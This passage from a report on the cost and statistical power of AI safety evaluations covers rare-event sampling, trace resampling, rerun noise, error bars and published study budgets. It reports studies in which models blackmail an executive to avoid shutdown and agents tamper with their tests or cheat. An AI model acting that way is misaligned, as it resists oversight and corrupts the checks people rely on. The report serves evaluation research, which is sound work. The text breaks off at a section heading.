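The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. If the unsafe version produces a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence of that answer has a weight of 1/1,000.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the reduction was greater for rarer behaviours. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, ordinary sampling would need 30,000 samples just to be fairly sure of seeing such a behaviour once. But their comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer, and some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low for ordinary sampling to check.

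Independent groups can't use this method on closed models, because steering requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models without reasoning, though they give formulas for reasoning traces and conversations. Long outputs may be difficult because each sample's weight in the estimate is a product of one ratio for every token. Over thousands of tokens, small differences between the two models multiply, and a few samples can dominate the estimate.

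A precise rate for one wording of a request may also be a poor guide to the rate for another. When Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase each request 25 times, the estimated rates often changed by several powers of ten. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer about once in 8 million samples when asked a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 28% of the time when asked the paraphrase with the highest rate. A safety group would probably learn more from sampling 25 wordings 100 times each than from sampling one wording 2,500 times.

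### Finding the step that led to an answer

A sentence in a reasoning trace, such as a plan to deceive the user, can look decisive without having caused the answer. To test its effect, researchers cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model continue from there many times. They then compare the answers with those from continuations that keep the sentence. If the answers hardly differ, the sentence probably had little effect.

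Suppose a trace has S sentences and L tokens, and the researcher continues it R times from each sentence. A continuation from the start writes about L tokens and one from the end writes almost none, so the average is about half the trace:

output tokens ≈ S × R × L ÷ 2

For a trace of 100 sentences and 8,000 tokens, sampling 100 continuations from each sentence, at an average of 4,000 tokens each, produces 40 million output tokens. These cost $800 at Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million, or $20 at $0.50 per million. The lower price is realistic for a cheap model, since Peng and colleagues list three at $0.47 to $0.60. The model also has to read the earlier part of the trace for each continuation, which adds about 40 million input tokens. At Opus 5.5's prices, these would cost $160 without caching and about $8 if nearly all of them came from the cache.

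*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model solving mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and the researchers sampled 100 continuations per sentence. By the formula, that is about 288,000 continuations and 600 million output tokens, which would cost about $300 at $0.50 per million tokens and $12,000 at $20. The researchers then repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model. They needed problems that the model solved only some of the time, because they couldn't see a sentence's effect on the answer if the answer was always the same. They ran 1,000 problems ten times each to find ten suitable ones.

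Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. In one trace, the model was heading toward a wrong answer until sentence 13, where it planned to convert a number by another method, and the share of correct continuations rose sharply. A cheaper test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, did not show that this step was important.

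If the model replaces the missing sentence with one that means the same thing, the continuation reveals little about the original sentence's effect. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only continuations in which the replacement had a different meaning. For some sentences, this left fewer than ten of the 100 continuations, too few for a stable estimate.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used the method to study a fictional office scenario in which models that learn they are about to be shut down sometimes blackmail the executive responsible. The models' traces often mention self-preservation, which could suggest a motive. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. If the traces averaged 100 sentences, this took 800,000 continuations. When the researchers removed an idea,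 it often reappeared later in the trace, so they also resampled until it stayed out of the whole trace.

Removing statements about self-preservation barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, while removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Someone reading only the traces could easily have concluded the opposite. Macar and colleagues note that a model's internal reasons may differ from what it writes, so the result is evidence against a self-preservation motive but doesn't rule one out.

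They used a cheaper design to study how a model screens job applicants. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces, sampled only one continuation from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences across traces. These continuations cost as much as sampling 100 per sentence for five traces. This design estimates the average effect of a type of sentence, such as a remark that the applicant is overqualified, but can't show the effect of one particular sentence.

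Macar and colleagues call computational cost the main limitation of resampling and suggest concentrating on selected positions in the trace. Testing every tenth sentence would cut the cost of the $800 example to $80 and still show gradual changes. When Macar and colleagues gave a model a misleading hint about a question, for example, the hint's influence usually built up over the whole trace. But testing every tenth sentence would only narrow a sudden change down to a group of ten sentences.

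These studies mostly use open-weight models, which cost less, provide the full trace and can continue from the middle of it. Two of the three methods in *Thought Anchors* also measure or alter the model's internal attention, which requires the weights. The findings therefore come mainly from models smaller or less capable than those that most concern safety researchers, and nobody outside the labs can easily check whether the findings hold for a closed frontier model.

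Agent runs are harder to resample because the researcher also has to restore the sandbox to its state at each turn. If a 100-turn run costs $10 and continuing it costs $5 on average, 100 continuations from every turn would cost $50,000. The average is likely to be higher than $5 because the model has to process a longer history at later turns. Sampling 20 continuations from each of ten chosen turns would reduce the cost to about $1,000, but could reveal only large changes in behavior.

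## How a fixed budget limits statistical power

The budget and the price of a run limit the number of runs in each condition, and the size of the change that a study can detect depends on that number. Before spending anything, researchers can calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that the study would detect with a chosen probability (usually 80%).

### From dollars to detectable effects

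Suppose an agent tampers with its tests in about half of its runs, and a researcher wants to know whether a warning in the prompt changes that rate. Each run counts as 1 if the agent tampers and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of one such result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the rate p is 50%. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n, and comparing two conditions adds the variances of both averages. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its random error, is therefore:

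standard error = √(2 × 0.25 ÷ n) = 0.707 ÷ √n

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large in at most 5% of studies. To pass this test, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that size, the study would detect it only half the time, because the observed difference falls below the true one as often as above it. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total:

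minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × 0.707 ÷ √n ≈ 1.98 ÷ √n

The table applies this formula to a budget of $10,000 per condition. The last column gives the cost of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points.

| Cost per run | Runs per condition | Minimum detectable effect | Cost per condition to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10,000 | 2 points | $1,600 |
| $10 | 1,000 | 6 points | $16,000 |
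| $100 | 100 | 20 points | $157,000 |
| $1,000 | 10 | formula fails | $1.6 million |

The smallest effect a study can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times the money. At $10 per run, a study with two conditions costs $20,000 to detect a difference of about 6 points, $80,000 to detect 3 and $320,000 to detect 1.6. Adding conditions without increasing the budget also reduces precision. Splitting $20,000 among four conditions instead of two raises the smallest detectable effect from 6.3 to 8.9 points.

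With ten runs per condition, the formula gives 63 points, which is impossible because a 50% rate can't rise or fall by more than 50 points. Fisher's exact test doesn't rely on the bell-curve approximation behind the formula. Under that test, if the agent tampers in 5 of 10 runs without the warning, the difference is significant only if it tampers in 0 or 10 of the runs with it. Some runs do cost this much, such as the $2,600 attempt at a large program in Epoch AI's MirrorCode. A few such runs can show that an agent is able to do something, but they can't support a comparison of rates unless the difference is very large.

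### Why rare behaviors need more runs

For any two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is the square of 2.8, before rounding.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition | Both conditions at $2 per run | Both conditions at $10 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | $1,500 | $7,700 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | $800 | $4,000 |
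| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | $9,200 | $46,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | $94,000 | $470,000 |

A 10-point difference is easier to detect when rates are near 10% than when they are near 50%, because outcomes vary less when most runs end the same way. But researchers who study a rare behavior usually want to know whether something doubles or halves its rate. When the lower rate p is small, detecting a doubling takes about 24 ÷ p runs per condition, which is about eight times as many as it takes to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

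A group with little money can make the behavior it is studying more common, for instance by putting the agent under more pressure to cheat. Raising the baseline rate from 1% to 10% cuts the cost of detecting a doubling of that rate by more than 90%. The group then has to argue, without evidence from the cheaper experiment, that a warning that works under heavy pressure also works in ordinary use.

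### New tasks or more repeats

These formulas assume that every run is independent, with its own task. In practice, researchers often run a limited set of tasks several times each. Outcomes then vary for two reasons. Between-task variance arises because some tasks produce the behavior more often than others, and within-task variance arises because the same task can turn out differently each time. With N tasks and R repeats of each:

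variance of the mean = (between-task variance + within-task variance ÷ R) ÷ N

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. In its example, success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which gives a between-task variance of 1/12 and a within-task variance of 1/6. Running each task twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, however many there are, while doubling the number of tasks halves it.

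The next table divides 1,000 runs in different ways, using the same variances.

| Tasks | Repeats per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 50 | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 29 points |

If new tasks are free, a researcher estimating an average rate should use each run on a new task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found the same with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls mainly on more questions.

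The last row of the table shows why repeats of one task don't count as independent. A thousand runs measure that task's rate very precisely but provide little information about other tasks, because they all share whatever makes the task unusually easy or hard. A researcher who treats them as independent would report a standard error of about 1.6 points for the average over all tasks, when the true figure is 29. Miller recommends averaging the repeats for each task first, then calculating the standard error from the task averages.

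The same problem can be expressed as a loss of runs. If ρ is the between-task share of the total variance, then:

effective number of independent runs = N × R ÷ [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

In Miller's example ρ is one third, so ten repeats of 100 tasks are worth 250 independent runs.

Repeats make more sense when tasks are expensive to create. Minimizing the variance for a given total cost gives:

best number of repeats = √[(cost of a new task ÷ cost of a run) × (within-task variance ÷ between-task variance)]

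If writing and checking a task costs $200, the number of runs per task that gives the most statistical power on a fixed budget is about 14 at $2 per run but only 3 at $50 per run. Groups that run expensive agents therefore have more reason to pay for new tasks instead of more runs on existing ones.

Sometimes a researcher can add repeats but not new tasks. An established benchmark has a fixed number of tasks, and a study may concern only one scenario, such as the fictional office in which models blackmail an executive. Some repeats are also necessary to measure a score's precision. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agreed, one run per task would give the exact score, but the researcher can't know whether they agree without repeating some tasks. They suggest running every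 task once and a random quarter of them twice, then using the number of disagreements to set the width of the confidence interval. On a coding benchmark, this gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations than picking the same number of runs at random, with a median reduction of 31%. Researchers can also run a pilot and give more repeats to the tasks with the most variable outcomes, as *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes.

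### Tasks that share a source

Different tasks can also be too similar to count as independent. A safety group might write ten scenarios and have a model produce ten versions of each with new names and details. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how this approach affects the variability of scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it rose to 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignored the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

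The loss is smaller when tasks from one source have less in common. SWE-bench Verified takes all its bugs from 12 projects, and Qiu calculates that 40 bugs from two projects give about as much information as 26 chosen at random. On SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) found that fewer comparisons between agents were left unresolved when the sample included at least one task from every project.

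Researchers can widen their error bars to allow for shared sources. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity of results within each source. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, clustered errors were three times as large as ordinary ones. The adjustment is unreliable when a sample has few sources, because it has to use those few to estimate how much sources differ. Qiu estimates this from earlier results instead. For SWE-bench Verified, ten public submissions by other groups predicted the loss of precision for a typical new submission to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Published results are free, so a group with a small budget can check a benchmark this way before paying for any runs.

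### Comparing conditions on the same tasks

A researcher can gain precision without buying more runs by testing both conditions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. In this paired design, a task's difficulty affects both conditions, so it largely cancels out of the difference.

Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks twice, once with a warning and once without. It tampers in both runs of 40 tasks and in neither run of 48. It tampers only without the warning on 10 tasks, and only with the warning on 2. The tampering rates are therefore 50% without the warning and 42% with it. Under a test that ignores the pairing, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 26% of the time, so the result isn't significant. The paired test uses only the 12 tasks on which the outcomes differ. If the warning had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur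 3.9% of the time, so the result is significant.

Real agents rarely agree with themselves this often, and within-task variance can hide most of the benefit. In a paired design:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √[(D + W₁ ÷ R + W₂ ÷ R) ÷ N]

Here D is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the conditions, and W₁ and W₂ are the within-task variances. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, evenly spread difficulty, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success rates across questions. The table shows the minimum detectable effects under those assumptions.

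| Analysis | 1 repeat | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 14.1 points | 8.9 points |
| Paired | 12.9 points | 6.8 points |

Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 points for the paired design because he uses 1/9 for D, when his assumptions imply 1/12. The same error affects his advice that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference. The corrected minimum is about 730, but only if the within-task variance is zero. With one pass-or-fail answer per question from each model, the test would need about 3,600 questions.

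Pairing reduces the smallest detectable effect by 9% with one repeat and by 24% with ten, because repeats remove much of the noise that hides the agreement between conditions. Running 198 questions ten times costs ten times as much as running them once. Spending the same money on 1,980 different questions would lower the smallest effect detectable with pairing to 4.1 points.

Repeats are more useful when the two conditions have nearly the same effect on every task, which makes D small. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and settings and found that in paired comparisons, rerun noise is typically larger than noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, two models scoring about 50% have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single answers to be significant. Either pairing by question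 or averaging many answers to each question lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. These thresholds apply to the observed difference, and for 80% power the true difference has to be about 1.4 times as large.

In another example, Wang compared two training runs that began from the same model. The noise from the choice of SWE-bench tasks was only about a sixth of the rerun noise, so averaging 36 attempts at each task would reduce the detectable effect to about a quarter of its single-attempt size. But Wang's data all come from tests of whether answers are correct, and the effect of a safety intervention may vary more from task to task. If a warning stops an agent from cheating on some tasks but prompts it to cheat on others, D is large and more attempts at the same tasks won't reveal the average effect.

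*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam et al., 2026) shows how much pairing can help in an agent experiment. It tested whether a model repairs more programs if the prompt mentions its token limit. In the main experiment, an open-weight model attempted the same 136 tasks four times under each of five conditions, with the same random seeds in each. The resulting 544 runs per condition were planned to give at least 80% power to detect a 10-point difference. The success rate was 2.8 points lower when the prompt mentioned the limit than when it included an unrelated sentence of similar length (95% interval for the difference, −6.2 to +0.7). If the two sets of runs had been independent, the interval would have been about ±5.8 points instead of ±3.5, and narrowing it to ±3.5 would have taken nearly three times as many runs.

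This result is useful even though the difference wasn't significant, because the interval rules out a benefit of 10 points, the smallest effect of interest Nabi and colleagues had chosen in advance. A study with an interval of ±20 points could also report "no significant effect", but the warning or instruction it tested might still have a large effect.

In an experiment by Nabi and colleagues, an unrelated sentence saying only that the task was part of a batch of automated tests raised the success rate by 7.2 points over a prompt with no added sentence. Researchers who compare a safety warning with no warning could mistake this kind of effect for an effect of the warning's content. Adding a control condition with a neutral sentence solves the problem, but under a fixed total budget, going from two conditions to three raises the smallest detectable effect by 22%. Nabi and colleagues also planned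 a frontier-model experiment but dropped it because they had no cloud budget.

### How much agents vary between identical runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest direct measurement of rerun noise in agents. The study tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely one. Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 60,000 runs used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run, and 1.88 million tool calls. At $2 per run, a study of this size would cost $120,000.

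A group that made only one pass could have reported quite different scores for the same agent. Depending on the combination, the highest of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the lowest. The table shows four examples.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average | Lowest pass | Highest pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |
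| DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the results repeatable. Small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, can still change which token has the highest probability. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B generated the same first 93 tokens of reasoning, followed by "search" in one run and "check" in the other. In the "search" run, the agent looked in a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while in the "check" run it searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

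Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the behavior under study, as it did for DeepSWE-preview, whose score fell by 11 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, both for this reason and because it may only turn within-task variance into between-task variance, which repeated runs can't reduce.

Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard deviation of an agent's score between passes, σ, to calculate how many passes each agent needs to detect a difference of Δ:

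passes per agent = 2 × (2.8 × σ ÷ Δ)²

The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes 9 passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. On 500 tasks, that is 4,500 or 18,000 runs per agent. At $2 per run, comparing two agents would cost $18,000 or $72,000. The number of passes required depends heavily on the standard deviation. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 passes at the lowest observed standard deviation (0.7 points) and 51 at the highest (1.8 points).

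A group can estimate σ without paying for ten passes. Wang shows that calculating rerun noise from the outcomes of individual tasks is far more accurate than comparing a few overall scores, so two or three passes over a few hundred tasks can be enough. Estimating σ is worth doing for each new agent, since none of the three models was near the frontier and the scaffolds didn't use context compaction, which may add variation.

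These calculations cover only the noise from rerunning a fixed set of tasks. They can show that one agent is better at fixing these 500 bugs, but they don't account for the chance that another 500 bugs would favor the other agent. Wang gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions on which two models always give the same answers when asked again. If one gets 50 right and the other 52, repeating the test will always show a 2-point lead, but a new set of questions could easily reverse it.

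Under the assumptions of Miller's paired example, a test with 500 tasks can't reliably detect a difference smaller than 3.6 points in the wider population of tasks, even with unlimited repeats. The limit would be lower for two very similar agents. Safety researchers usually care about the wider population, because they want to know how a model behaves in situations like the test scenarios. A group that has already made nine passes would often learn more from a new set of scenarios than from 27 more passes over the old ones.

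### Error bars for small samples

Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For pass-or-fail outcomes with an observed rate s over n independent runs, the standard error and 95% confidence interval are:

standard error = √[s(1 − s) ÷ n]

95% interval = s ± 1.96 × standard error

If an agent cheats in 30 of 100 runs, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 39%. This calculation relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the individual results.

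*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many tests of advanced abilities are too small for the normal approximation. In the paper's simulations, a nominal 95% interval based on 100 runs contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The approximation fails most obviously when rates are near 0% or 100%, which is a particular problem for safety research because harmful behaviors are often rare. The table compares 95% intervals for an agent that misbehaves in none or one of 20 runs.

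| Method | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

If an agent misbehaves in none of 20 runs, the normal approximation implies that it certainly never misbehaves. If it misbehaves in one, the approximation gives an interval that includes negative rates. The other methods give sensible and similar answers. The Bayesian method starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the data.

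Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary, and Fisher's exact test has the same drawback for comparing two conditions. In small studies that were paired or had tasks sharing sources, only Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian methods came close to the intended coverage, and Miller's clustered standard errors did not.

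The simulations favor the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that those methods assume. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation. They disagree with Miller mainly about sample size, since he assumes a large number of questions and they accept the approximation for thousands. A better interval takes a few lines of code and adds almost nothing to the cost of the runs. It keeps a group from claiming more than 20 runs show, although it can't make those runs more informative.

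### Why underpowered studies exaggerate effects

A study with too few runs will usually miss a real effect. If it finds a statistically significant effect, its estimate of the effect's size will probably be too large, because only an overestimate can pass the significance test.

Suppose one agent is truly 2 points better than another and each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' data. With one pass per agent, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, so an observed difference must be at least 4.2 points to be significant. Any significant result favoring the better agent is therefore more than twice the true difference. The table shows how this changes with more passes over 500 tasks, at $2 per run.

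| Passes per agent | Cost for both agents | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | 16% | 4.2 points | 5.3 points |
| 4 | $8,000 | 47% | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 9 | $18,000 | 81% | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 36 | $72,000 | over 99% | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |

If 100 groups each ran the $2,000 version, about 16 would find a significant difference, and those differences would average 5.3 points. If only those 16 groups published their results, readers would see 16 studies that seemed to agree and would conclude that the difference was more than two and a half times its true size, even if every study had been done properly.

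When agent runs are expensive, studies use fewer of them, and their significant results exaggerate the true effect more. With ten runs per condition, a difference must be at least 50 percentage points to be significant on Fisher's exact test. If a warning reduced cheating by 20 points, any significant reduction found in a study of this size would be at least two and a half times the true one.

An exaggerated estimate also leads to a follow-up study that is too small. A group that believed the 5.3-point figure would calculate that two passes per agent were enough to replicate it. If the true difference is 2 points, two passes have only 27% power, so the replication would probably fail and the group might wrongly conclude there was no effect. Planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice, as Nabi and colleagues did, is safer than planning for the effect size seen in a small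 pilot. Publishing the interval for every comparison, whether or not the difference is significant, lets later researchers combine small studies into a less biased estimate.

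## What groups outside the labs have spent and measured

Published spending figures partly support the idea that cost limits sample size, which would give expensive studies fewer runs and wider error bars than cheap ones. In recent work, one run has cost from about a thirtieth of a cent to several hundred dollars, and the expensive projects usually run each task only once per model. But some cheap studies also run each task only once, and others could afford more runs but lacked tasks, human results to compare with, or people to check the outputs.

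### The price of one pass over an agent benchmark

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), from a Princeton-led team, tests agents on nine benchmarks that include coding, web browsing, science and customer service. According to Hugging Face, the team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 per run. The team made one pass for each of the 81 combinations of nine models and nine benchmarks, at an average cost of $494 per combination. Eight passes would have cost about $320,000. Another researcher, Ndzomga, independently reproduced the work and spent $46,000 on 242 evaluations.

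Costs varied widely around these averages. One pass over GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. The table shows the most expensive configuration on four of the benchmarks and the smallest difference between two agents that a comparison would detect with 80% power. The detectable difference assumes success rates near 50%, no pairing, and the variances from Miller's example in the previous section.

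| Benchmark | Tasks | One pass | Detectable difference | Eight passes | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $1,610 | 11 points | $12,880 | 7 points |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | $77 | 20 points | $616 | 13 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $1,600 | 28 points | $12,800 | 18 points |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $510 | 30 points | $4,080 | 19 points |

SWE-bench Verified Mini best supports the claim that cost limits sample size. It has 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the most expensive agent costs $32 per task. Running that agent on all 500 would cost $16,000 and lower the smallest detectable difference from 28 points to 9. On ScienceAgentBench, the number of tasks limits sample size more than cost does. Eight passes cost only $616 even with the most expensive agent, but repeating the benchmark doesn't add to its 102 tasks.

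Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better agent. On Online Mind2Web, a scaffold called Browser-Use scored 40% with Claude Sonnet 4 and cost $1,577, while the SeeAct scaffold scored 42% with GPT-5 and cost $171. With 300 tasks and one pass, the two-point difference in score is well within chance, but the first configuration cost about nine times as much. The two differ in both model and scaffold, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference in cost. A $22,000 test by a project called Exgentic is more informative because it varied how agents were set up on identical tasks. It found a 33-fold spread in cost, which Hugging Face attributes mainly to the scaffold. An independent group that chooses an expensive scaffold can therefore lose most of its sample size before it has compared any conditions.

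Benchmarks in which agents do research cost more per task. One pass over the 20 papers in PaperBench costs about $9,500 with OpenAI's o1, or $475 per paper including grading and graphics processors. At that price, comparing six models with three passes each would cost about $171,000. Because many groups couldn't afford the full benchmark, OpenAI also made a version that grades the code without running it. That version costs about $4,200 per pass but doesn't test whether the agent can reproduce a paper's results.

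MLE-bench, in which agents enter 75 past data-science competitions, costs about $5,500 per pass. About half of that pays for 1,800 GPU hours, so cheaper tokens would reduce only the other half. ResearchGym limits agents to $10 in model use and up to 24 hours on one GPU. Three passes over its five research tasks cost between $540 and $1,260. The low limit makes repeated runs affordable, but an agent that runs out of money or time may be recorded as unable to do the task.

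Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set has 68 mathematics problems, with a budget of up to $300 per attempt. All attempts together have cost more than $220,000, which would cover about 730 attempts at the full $300, or fewer than 11 per problem across all models tested. That many attempts can show that a model is able to solve a problem, but not how often it does.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Nvidia, tested 14 models in *OSWORLD-PRO* on 305 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They aren't an independent group in the sense used here, but an outside group would face much the same prices. Based on their costs per task, running all 305 tasks once costs $46 with the cheapest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, and $2,916 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The total for all 14 models is about $12,800.

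Their preferred grader, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, adds about $250 per pass, more than the $156 it costs to run GPT-5.6 Luna on all the tasks. A group that switches to a cheap model for its agent may therefore spend more on grading than on running the agent.

### What studies of model behavior have spent

The cheapest study with a published bill is *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026), a behavioral audit by two researchers at Kenyon, a small American college. It tested whether an emotional story sways a model that has to follow fixed rules. In one scenario, the model should refuse a loan because the applicant's credit score is 672 and the rules require at least 680. One condition adds a distressing account of the applicant's housing problems, and another adds neutral text of similar length. A third raises the credit score to 700, which changes the correct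 decision, to check that the models respond to facts at all.

The main experiment collected 16,564 valid responses from eight models and cost $5.35, or about 0.03 cents per call. The researchers ran each prompt 20 times. The emotional story changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The whole interval lies within the ±3 points that they treat as too small to matter in practice. Replicating ten experiments, including the checks and extensions, would cost about $65.

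The bill was low because the answers were short and most of the models were cheap. A call used about 570 tokens on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for half the total cost. Sending the same calls to Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $81 without reasoning. With the 9,700-token reasoning traces from the earlier example, it would cost about $3,300, more than 600 times the original bill.

Chun and Elkins tested two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but obtained only 581 valid responses. The interval for the effect ran from −9.3 to +6.5 points, about five times as wide as in the main experiment. Narrowing it to the same width would take about 26 times as many responses. Their side experiments cost between $1 and $8 each, so the larger version would have cost about $200 at most, and price alone doesn't explain the small sample. Nearly 18% of the reasoning models' outputs failed to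 follow the required format or role, and the researchers suggest that these models may need different prompts.

In another of their experiments, inserting an instruction to approve the request regardless of the rules raised the approval rate from 33.8% to 84.8%. By the formula in the previous section, about 11 independent runs per condition would give 80% power to detect a change of that size. With an agent that costs $100 per run, the two conditions together would cost about $2,200, so a group with little money can still study expensive agents if it looks for effects this large.

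In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied false claims by scientific agents. They gave ten models tools for searching the web and the scientific literature, and tested them on 1,295 biomedical questions. A grader model checked each agent's final answer and the claims in its reasoning. Agents often reached correct answers through false steps, which is also a concern for safety researchers who use reasoning traces as evidence. The full evaluation cost about $350, or 2.7 cents per run.

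*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) is a related study from the Swiss university EPFL and the company Asahi Kasei. The researchers gave ten agents up to five simulated experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms governed a chemical reaction. Two grader models scored 1,200 of the agents' reasoning traces on four steps, such as updating beliefs and predicting what each hypothesis implied. Each agent had 120 scored traces, three from each of 40 reactions. When calculating intervals for the scores, the researchers grouped the three traces from each reaction to avoid counting them as independent evidence.

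| Study | Run by | Bill or number of runs | Tasks | Runs per task | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Princeton-led team | $40,000 for 21,730 runs | 9 benchmarks | 1 | None for rerun noise |
| Wang and colleagues | Nvidia | About $12,800 for 4,270 runs | 305 | 1 | None |
| Feng and colleagues | Beihang University, Shanghai AI Laboratory | $350 for 12,950 runs | 1,295 | 1 | None |
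| Kuroki and colleagues | EPFL, Asahi Kasei | 2,000 runs, 1,200 traces graded | 200 | 1 | 95% |
| Chun and Elkins | Kenyon College | $5.35 for 16,564 calls | 9 scenarios | 20 per prompt | 95% |

The bills in this table differ by a factor of more than 7,000, but most of the studies made between 2,000 and 22,000 runs. These studies weren't chosen at random, so the pattern is only suggestive, but other safety research fits it. Angell and colleagues and Macar and colleagues got their very large samples from open-weight models. Researchers seem to get large samples by choosing cheap models and short tasks. The main effect of cost is therefore that the most capable models and the longest tasks get much less study, which a count of runs alone can hide.

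Nabi and colleagues also dropped their frontier-model experiment because of cost, and Sun and colleagues left out the max reasoning setting for the same reason. Neither group reduced the number of repeats.

### The reasons given for single runs

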